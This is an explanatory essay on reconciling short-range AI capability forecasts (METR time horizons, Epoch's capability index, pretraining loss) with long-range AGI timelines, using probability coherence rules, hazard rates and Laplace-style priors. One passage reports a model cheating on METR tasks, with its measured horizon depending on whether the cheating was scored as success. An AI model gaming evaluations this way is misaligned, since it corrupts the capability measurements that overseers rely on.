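# How near-term AI capability forecasts fit together with long-range AI timelines

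## Short-range and long-range forecasts of AI capability

Short-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover the next one to four years and predict measurable results, such as a benchmark score or the length of task a model can finish. Long-range forecasts concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Different people often make the two kinds of forecast, for different purposes. But both describe the same future, so a forecast over one range limits which forecasts make sense over the other.

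Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 expects the models of late 2030 to be only modestly better than today's, and also expects AGI by the end of 2035. These forecasts are consistent, but together they imply that trends which have held or steepened since 2024 will soon slow. They also imply that AI will cover nearly the whole distance from today's models to expert level in five years, after covering little of it in the previous four. She therefore needs to explain what would change around 2031 to speed up progress.

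### Timelines as curves

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative curve, which gives for each date the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. Such a curve can rise or stay level but never fall, and it need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never arrive. Hers might look like this:

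| By the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI has arrived | 3% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Her probability of AGI reaches 10% at the end of 2030, 50% at the end of 2034 (her median), and 80% at the end of 2040. The median alone leaves out most of this. Someone else with the same median could put 35% on AGI by 2030, and would expect a very different decade.

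A conditional forecast assumes that some other event does or does not happen. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Her curve then has 90 percentage points remaining, 50 of them in the next five years, so her chance of AGI by the end of 2035 becomes 50/90, or about 56%. The same calculation for a single year gives the hazard rate. The condition can also be a different kind of event, such as governments halting large training runs. She might say 20% by 2035 with a halt and 70% without one, which is consistent with her overall 60% only if she thinks a halt has a one-in-five chance.

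Short-range forecasts usually turn the question around: they fix a date and spread the probability over a quantity. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a forecast she had made that January about the longest software task, in human working time, that the best model would complete half the time at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. If H(t) is the best result so far at date t, and T is the date when it first reaches some level h, then

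P(H(t) ≥ h) = P(T ≤ t).

Cotra's median forecast therefore implied a 50% chance that the 24-hour milestone would arrive by the end of 2026. In this sense, a short-range forecast and a timeline describe the same set of possible paths, one by estimating capability at a given date and the other by estimating when a given capability will arrive. In practice, the two are hard to connect because nobody knows what level on the measured scale corresponds to AGI.

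### What short-range forecasts measure

Cotra's quantity is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with METR colleagues, introduced it in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, analysts next fit a logistic curve for the agent's chance of success on a task of human length t. In its simplest form the curve is

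p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a reflects the agent's ability and b how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which is e^(a/b). Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). The gap between the two therefore depends only on b, and if b stays about the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same pace. The trends METR has measured for the two are in fact very similar.

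The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

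In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and data from Ziegler and colleagues showed it doubling about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 the doubling time shortened to about four months, and METR began to run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Cotra notes that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable. The estimate can also depend heavily on the scoring rules. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that in June the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

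METR responded with a new set of much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information, they found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month doubling time. If a work week is 40 hours, the result matches Cotra's 80th percentile, though it was measured on different tasks. The 80% horizon is far shorter, at two to three hours as of September, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

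So the original tasks can no longer separate the newest models. The longer tasks can, but less reliably, because most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured. The growth rate of the time horizon is better supported than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times on METR's earlier tasks through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias the check could not test.

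Time horizons can also double at a steady rate while ability grows somewhat unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Part of the past growth in horizons may therefore have required relatively little improvement in ability, which matters when extrapolating the trend.

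The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research group Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from over three dozen benchmarks, into one number. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that took several benchmarks. According to Globaia's explanation beside its plot of the index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, and only differences between scores are informative. The two models were released in June 2024 and August 2025, so 20 points is roughly the progress made in those fourteen months. Whether a ten-point increase near 170 represents the same gain in ability as one near 130 depends on a modelling choice.

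Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 would have brought the best score to about 167 by then, so the record is above the trend.

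Effective compute is an input to AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) defines it as A × C, where C is the computation spent on training and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computation, A has tripled. The paper estimates that A grows about 3.5-fold a year. 80,000 Hours uses annual growth of threefold for algorithms and fourfold for training computation, which makes twelvefold for effective compute. Effective compute has no natural unit, so it has to be expressed relative to some model. At twelvefold a year, frontier models would now have roughly 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That figure is an extrapolation, and the growth of pretraining, the first stage of training, has slowed somewhat as companies moved computation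 into reinforcement learning, which now takes up more than half of all training computation.

The closest thing to a direct measure of pretraining progress is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The ECI accelerated less sharply, rising about 23 points a year from early February to Fable 5.2 in November, less than double its earlier rate. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for one possible explanation of the break in the loss trend, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then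 got the delayed gains all at once. If so, the faster decline should not last. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who predicts stagnation therefore has to specify the measure, because the trend in one can change sharply while the trend in another barely changes over the same months.

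### What long-range forecasts are about

Long-range milestones have no such scale, and forecasters define them by what the AI could replace or outperform. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use two such milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Neither date is an AGI date in the sense used here, though a reader who sees only the year could easily mistake it for one.

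Definitions of AGI differ partly because people use them for different purposes. Someone worried about AI taking over AI research cares only about coding and experiments, while someone thinking about employment needs a definition that covers many kinds of work. Definitions also differ over which humans the AI must outperform. A guide from 80,000 Hours describes AGI as doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans and puts the chance of it by 2035 above 50%, but elsewhere it refers to systems that can do most remote work, which is a lower bar. Any disagreement between its 2035 estimate and a forecast of AI that outperforms top experts in every field would be largely about definitions.

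Some forecasters tie the distant milestone to a measured quantity, so short-range forecasts of that quantity can be used directly to estimate when the milestone will arrive. Kokotajlo's forecast includes a guess at the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which he cut from three years to one in April. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at a doubling time near four months is enough alone to bring the milestone forward by about half a year.

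### Capability, usefulness and economic effect

"A dull few years" can mean at least three things. Measured capability may level off, with time horizons no longer doubling and the ECI flattening. Capability may keep rising while models become only slightly more useful in actual jobs. Or models may become much more useful with little visible effect on output, employment or profits.

The gap between the first and the second is already large. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times come from people with no prior knowledge of the project. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In the new tasks that call for judgment, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that METR found none of them good enough,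 although the best model moved from clearly below the standard to borderline above it within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between METR's time horizons and performance in real work, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The real work tasks that models complete with 80% success take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Both sets of figures are rough, because the longer horizons are inferred from ECI scores and each company has its own mix of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a gap of this size is not very surprising.

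Whether the gap is stable matters more for forecasting. If it stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, then at the current pace real work would follow the same curve as the benchmark a year and a half later. METR did find similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, usefulness could grow much more slowly than the benchmark trend, even if that trend continues.

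Gains in AI capability take further time to affect the economy. If coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output rises to a little less than double, because the other half takes as long as before. Revenue has nevertheless grown quickly. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at around $100 billion a year, growing threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a 5.5-fold rate in 2026 up to September. Revenue is some evidence that AI is useful and weaker evidence that it increases output. It could keep growing for a while after capability stalled, as more firms adopted existing models.

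How much more the imagined forecaster has to assume therefore depends on what she meant. If she expects only AI's economic effects to be unremarkable until 2030, capability can follow its present trend to AGI without accelerating later, and she only has to explain why adoption is slow. If she expects measured capability itself to stall, she needs something to restart it and then drive it unusually fast. AI could do this by speeding up the research that produces better AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours expects the opposite pattern, with fast progress until about 2030 and then either AGI or a marked slowdown as money, chips and researchers become harder to add.

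## Probability rules that link forecasts for different dates

Some forecasts contradict each other no matter how AI develops. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Three rules are enough to check most pairs of timeline forecasts for coherence.

### Monotonicity, nesting and the chain rule

A cumulative probability never falls as the date gets later. Anyone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2040 has made a mistake, because if AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040. This rule applies to the first time something happens, but not to conditions that can lapse, such as an AI system being the current winner of a forecasting contest.

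A milestone also cannot be more likely by a given date than another milestone it requires. Suppose someone puts 20% on AI matching expert software engineers by 2032 and 30% on AI matching experts at all cognitive work by 2032. Software engineering is cognitive work, so the probability for all cognitive work can be at most 20%. The two forecasts could be consistent if AGI is defined as matching experts at "nearly all" cognitive work, with software engineering as an exception, but that is not very plausible.

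Even with several precursors, this nesting rule gives only an upper limit. If AGI consists of four abilities, each 80% likely by 2035, the chance of AGI by 2035 could be anywhere from 20%, if at most one ability is ever missing, to 80%, if they always arrive or fail together. Multiplying the four chances gives 41%, but that assumes independence. Davidson (2021) tries a model of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and calls its independence assumption fairly unrealistic.

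The chain rule connects an earlier date t to a later date T:

P(by T) = P(by t) + P(not by t) × P(by T, given not by t).

People break this rule more easily because they seldom write down its last term, the chance of AGI by the later date if it has not arrived by the earlier one. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, then say that if it has not arrived by 2030, the whole approach has probably failed and the chance by 2040 is perhaps 20%. The first and last of these forecasts give a 2040 probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%, rather than 50%, so at least one of the three has to change.

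All three rules apply to forecasts that one person makes at one time, about the same events and under the same conditions. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, and in November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The higher probability for the earlier date doesn't violate monotonicity, because the events differ and Kokotajlo had changed his mind in between. Differences in conditions are easier to miss. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who allows for government intervention can give a lower chance for the same milestone and date without disagreeing about the technology.

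Those forecasts also satisfy the nesting rule automatically. Halstead starts from the model's simulated futures, each with a date for the Automated Coder and a date for AI that matches top experts. Halstead then adjusts the gap between the two dates in some of them and reweights them all to fit a separate forecast for the Automated Coder. Neither step can put the second date before the first, so the milestones stay in order in every simulated future, whereas separate guesses for each milestone could break the rule.

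### From 10% in 2030 to 50% in 2040

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Her forecasts imply that if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that it arrives in the following ten years is 40/90, or about 44%.

To get yearly figures, suppose the hazard rate h stays constant within each period, so that the chance of getting through k years without AGI is (1 − h)^k. The chance of getting through the four years to 2030 is 90%:

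h = 1 − 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 2.6% a year.

For the ten years after that, the chance of no AGI is 50/90:

h = 1 − (50/90)^(1/10) ≈ 5.7% a year.

Her hazard rate therefore more than doubles. If it had stayed at 2.6% for all fourteen years, her chance of AGI by 2040 would be 1 − 0.9^(14/4), which is 31%. The other 19 points come from her belief that AGI is more likely to arrive in a given year of the 2030s than in a given year of the late 2020s. If she rejected that belief but kept her 50% for 2040, her hazard rate would be a constant 4.8% a year, and she would have to raise her figure for 2030 to 18%.

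Four years without AGI lower her chance of AGI by 2040 from 50% to 44%, but each of the years that follow is more likely to bring AGI than each of the last four was. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, analyse the same pattern in the search for a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in each. The chance that it is in the desk drops to 67% after four empty drawers and to 33% after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four and 33% after seven. With n drawers, a prior chance L that the letter is in the desk and i drawers already searched, the chance for the next drawer is L/(n − iL), which grows with i.

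If someone spreads their probability of AGI evenly over a fixed span of years and leaves the rest for "never", the hazard (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) must also rise as those years pass. They can therefore become more doubtful that AGI will ever come while giving it a higher chance of arriving next year than they gave it for last year.

### What the shape of the hazard means

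The hazard can rise even when progress is steady. A train two hours away and moving at constant speed has almost no chance of arriving in the next minute, but a good chance of arriving around the time it is due. Similarly, someone who thinks that today's AI lacks several abilities, and that researchers will supply them at a steady pace, should assign a low hazard now and a higher one later. The forecaster's move from 2.6% to 5.7% fits that view, but it also fits one in which progress stalls and then speeds up, so we can't tell from the two probabilities which view is behind them.

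Under a flat hazard, the expected remaining wait is the same however long the wait has already lasted. This would suit AGI if everything depended on one insight that, until someone has it, is equally likely to occur each year. A flat hazard also always makes next year the most likely year for AGI, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived before then. At 4.8% a year, next year is the most likely even though the median is fourteen years away.

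The hazard can fall because the world changes, for instance if companies can no longer afford to expand their computing power, or because the forecaster learns something. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AGI is easy, with a 20% chance of arriving each year, and that it is hard, with a 1% chance each year. Her hazard for the first year is 10.5%. After ten years without AGI, the hard case has become far more probable and her hazard has dropped to 3%, even though the yearly chance in each case stayed the same. A forecaster whose hazard falls over time is therefore not necessarily predicting that research will slow down.

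Published forecasts take all three shapes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the average forecast on the site Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. This implies a hazard of 7% to 9% a year up to 2029, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year, and nearly 10% a year for the next four years. The hazard is therefore flat or rises slightly. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Counting from mid-2026, the hazard falls from about 23% a year before January 2030 to 13% a year over the next five years.

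Kokotajlo's probability for the arrival of AI at the level of top experts rises and then falls across US presidential terms. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists it as 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. The implied hazards for the three terms are about 11%, 15% and 10% a year. A natural reading is that the next several years are unusually favourable, and that if they pass without success, something important was missing. The percentages alone do not show whether this is Kokotajlo's reason.

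### How uneventful years lower the hazard

Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest formula for estimating the chance of an event from years in which it hasn't happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknant chance p of success, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Researchers commonly date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. Davidson counts 64 years without success from then to 2020, which gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

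Laplace's rule has an awkward implication, however. Someone applying it in 1956 would have put 50% on AGI in the first year of research and 91% on AGI within ten years. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial: with trials of one month, the ten-year figure is 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove this second problem by letting the trials shrink towards zero length. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years becomes

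1 / (1 + t/T).

Sevilla and Erdil's version retains the original's initial optimism. They warn that both versions give poor guidance when the record so far is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Davidson's answer is to choose the starting optimism deliberately. In the generalised rule, the chance of success in the first trial is 1/N, and after n failures the chance for the next trial is

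1 / (N + n/v).

The number v, which Davidson calls virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a hundred failures cut an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200 with v = 1, but only to 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials and matches Laplace's rule when N = 2.

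The formula does not supply the first-trial probability, so Davidson estimates it by looking at other ambitious goals of scientific fields, how often technologies transform work and society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. These comparisons suggest values from about 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central choice, though Davidson describes all the arguments as fairly weak. With 1/300, a start in 1956 and v = 1, the formula gives a 4% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036.

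The same formula, extended to the end of 2026, gives these chances of AGI. Each row uses a different first-trial probability, and v is 1 in every row.

| First-trial probability | By 2030, counting from 1956 | By 2040, counting from 1956 | By 2030, counting from 2000 | By 2040, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5% | 16% | 13% | 34% |
| 1/50 | 3% | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

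Davidson considers 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, so earlier failures to build AGI may be weak evidence about later chances. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 roughly doubles the estimates from Laplace's rule, since it discards most of the failures. It makes almost no difference with a first-trial probability of 1/300, because a forecaster who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years without it.

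The absence of AGI by 2030 would, on its own, be weak evidence about when it will arrive. Under Laplace's rule with a 1956 start, four more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1/72 to 1/76. Under Davidson's central assumptions, they lower it from 1/370 to 1/374. Davidson draws the same conclusion about the decades before 2020. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% must have started with a very low estimate, because the years without AGI cannot alone bring a moderate estimate down that far.

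Davidson also counts trials by computation instead of by year, with each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as one trial. This raises the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%, partly because it puts more weight on a late start date. The chance per trial still falls with every failure, but the chance per calendar year can rise if computation grows fast enough to fit more trials into each year. An average over several definitions of a trial, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gives 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

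These figures are far below current forecasts. Metaculus's hazard of 7% to 10% a year is at least five times what Laplace's rule gives with a 1956 start, and more than twenty times what Davidson's central values give. The main reason is that the framework uses the fact that AGI does not exist yet but ignores how capable existing systems are and how quickly they improve. In 2021 Davidson expected this omission to make the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. The omitted evidence now includes week-long software tasks and proofs of famous conjectures, which suggests that the figures are too low. The framework is therefore a poor basis for a forecast in 2026, though it is a reasonable account of how little to conclude from the fact that AGI has not arrived yet.

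The falling hazard in Davidson's model also comes partly from treating AGI as a single jump. When Davidson instead requires several steps in sequence, each of unknown difficulty, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. In such a model, early years without AGI hardly count as evidence against it, because nobody could have finished all the steps by then. Whether the hazard should be rising or falling in 2027 depends on how many steps remain, not on the date alone.

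### Why medians mislead

Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by its median, and readers then add and subtract medians as if they were fixed dates, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose the Automated Coder has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the step from there to AGI independently has the same odds. Each step has a median of one year, so adding the medians puts AGI two years away. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, and the median time to AGI is eleven years.

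| Automated Coder arrives | AGI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 2 | 36% |
| Year 1 | Year 11 | 24% |
| Year 10 | Year 11 | 24% |
| Year 10 | Year 20 | 16% |

The two published medians would be year 1 for the Automated Coder and year 11 for AGI. There is a 24% chance of rapid early progress followed by a decade of delay, which is what the medians seem to predict, but the same chance of the opposite path, in which little happens for ten years and AGI follows a year later. The difference between two medians is therefore not a forecast of the time between two events, and dividing an amount of progress by that difference does not give anyone's expected speed. To forecast either, a forecaster has to estimate how long the second step would take if the first came early, and how long if it came late.

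Experienced forecasters use the shortcut too. In April 2025, Eli Lifland started from a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and added a year to get 2031 for AGI. Adding a year is exact if the gap is one year in every possible future, and a rough approximation otherwise.

Comparing different summaries of a forecast also causes errors. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the most likely year, the median, and the date its model produces when every input takes its median value. The last can differ considerably from the median of the simulations, for the same reason that adding median delays does not generally give the median total delay. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had postponed its forecast, but they compared the older most likely year with newer medians or with the model's output for median inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move from 2028 to the end of 2030,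 but this comparison exaggerated the shift. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

Each year without AGI also pushes the median date back, by an amount that depends on the hazard. If the hazard is flat, each quiet year pushes the date back by one year. Under Sevilla and Erdil's formula, the median wait always equals the time already elapsed, so each quiet year pushes the date back by two. For the forecaster with 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, four quiet years push the median back by a little under two years in total, if her hazard stays at 5.7% after 2040. A delay can also widen the forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it might become less confident if the Automated Coder milestone started to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years,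 in which computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly.

### How little the rules forbid

A 10% chance of AGI by 2030 is coherent with any chance from 10% to 100% by 2040, and even with a 99% chance by the end of 2031. A forecaster can also coherently expect only modest progress until 2030 and give AGI a 10% chance by then and a 60% chance by 2035. Her figures imply that the hazard, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, rises from 2.6% to about 15% a year.

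Benchmark forecasts constrain timelines even less, because the probability rules don't connect scores to AGI. A forecaster could expect time horizons to stay flat until 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2031 without breaking these rules. Most people would call that inconsistent, and they may be right to doubt it, but they are relying on beliefs about how long a task AGI must be able to complete and how quickly horizons can grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and AGI to be decades away, if they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for the abilities that matter. It cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines.

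So a critic who says a slow start contradicts an early AGI date usually needs another premise, such as that capability grows smoothly or that it cannot grow many times faster than it ever has. These premises are claims about AI research that evidence can support or undermine. The critic also needs to quantify them, because we can't tell from a rise in the hazard from 2.6% to 15% a year how much faster capability would have to improve.

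## How fast later progress must be after a slow start

To work out how fast AI would have to improve, we need a scale for measuring its capability and a level on that scale that counts as reaching the milestone.

### The required later rate

Let D be the distance from today's AI to the milestone, and T the number of years until the date forecast for it. Progress runs at a slow rate s until year t. The slow period covers s·t of the distance, which leaves D − s·t for the remaining T − t years. The required later rate is therefore

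r = (D − s·t) / (T − t).

In a stylised example, the best AI has a time horizon of 4 hours, and AGI arrives when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. The horizon doubles only once in the first four years, so about eight remain.

If AGI arrives in year 12, the eight doublings must happen in eight years, a rate of one a year. This is four times the rate of the slow period, but well below the 1.7 doublings a year that a seven-month doubling time implies. If AGI arrives in year 6, the same eight doublings must happen in two years, a rate of four a year, or one every three months.

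| AGI arrives in | Doublings a year needed after year 4 | Doubling time | Multiple of the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 4 | 3 months | 16 |
| Year 8 | 2 | 6 months | 8 |
| Year 10 | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 |
| Year 12 | 1 | 12 months | 4 |

The required rate climbs steeply for early dates because there is less time to catch up. The formula can be rewritten as

r = D/T + (D/T − s) × t/(T − t).

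D/T is the steady rate that would reach the milestone on time with no slow period. The rest of the required later rate makes up for the slow years, and it equals the yearly shortfall during those years multiplied by the ratio of slow years to remaining years. For AGI in year 12, the steady rate is 0.75 doublings a year and catching up adds 0.25. For AGI in year 6, the steady rate is 1.5 and catching up adds 2.5.

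The required rate r is an average. If progress speeds up evenly from the slow rate s until AGI arrives, the final rate has to be 2r − s. That is 1.75 doublings a year if AGI arrives in year 12, and 7.75 a year, or one every six to seven weeks, if it arrives in year 6. A forecaster who expects early AGI after a slow start therefore has to assume either a sudden speed-up or a very high final rate.

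### Steep against the slow period or against history

Any path that falls behind and then catches up is steep compared with its own slow period, so that steepness alone doesn't make it implausible. The later rate is an extraordinary claim only if it is well above any past rate of AI progress. People who call such a path implausibly steep may be making either comparison.

The record of past progress depends on which years and tasks we use. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

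| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 170 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| From 2023 | 170 | 165 days | 2.2 |
| From 2023 | 228 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| From 2024 | 170 | 109 days | 3.4 |
| From 2024 | 228 | 89 days | 4.1 |
| Reported November 2026 | New, longer tasks | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

The figure of 1.7 a year comes from METR rounding 196 days up to seven months. Progress over the same years looked faster on the larger set of tasks, partly because using that set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Some of the apparent change of pace therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

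Even so, AGI in year 12 requires a slower pace than any in the table. AGI in year 6 requires more than double the pace of 2019 to 2025, but about the pace METR measured from 2024. If AI made almost no progress for four years and then returned to 3.3 doublings a year, it would complete the remaining eight doublings in 2.4 years and reach the threshold in the first half of year 7.

The same arithmetic applies to the forecaster who expects only modest progress until the end of 2030 and AGI by the end of 2035. The 80% time horizon was two to three hours in September 2026, and Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder is an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Going from 2.5 hours to 2,000 takes 9.6 doublings. If "modest" means one doubling by the end of 2030, the other 8.6 must happen in the next five years, at 1.7 a year. That is the pace of 2019 to 2025 and about half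 of today's, so on these numbers her forecast doesn't require an explosion in the 2030s. AGI is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so reaching it would probably take more doublings.

Unlike someone who expects the present trend to continue, she still has to explain why progress would stop and then restart. The cause of the stop has to be one that can go away, such as a shortage of computing power or a missing ability that researchers can later supply. If progress stopped because the known methods could produce little further improvement, that would explain the slow years but make a restart less likely.

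Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that for AI to complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, the length of tasks it can complete would have to double every 96 days. The essay forecasts a doubling every 170 days, compared with about 210 historically, so it gives the milestone only a 25% chance. Partly for this reason, it lowers the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

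Five months later, METR's revised figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so a rate that had looked twice as fast as the historical trend was close to the recent one. But to reach a month of work, or about 167 hours, the 80% horizon would have to grow from two to three hours in September 2026 by about six doublings in sixteen months, or one every 80 days or so. If the figures are comparable, the horizon has grown more slowly than the deadline required.

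A forecaster who needs progress to exceed the recorded rate can point out that the pace has changed before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Time horizons were already growing at their faster rate during that period, so this would be a second acceleration.

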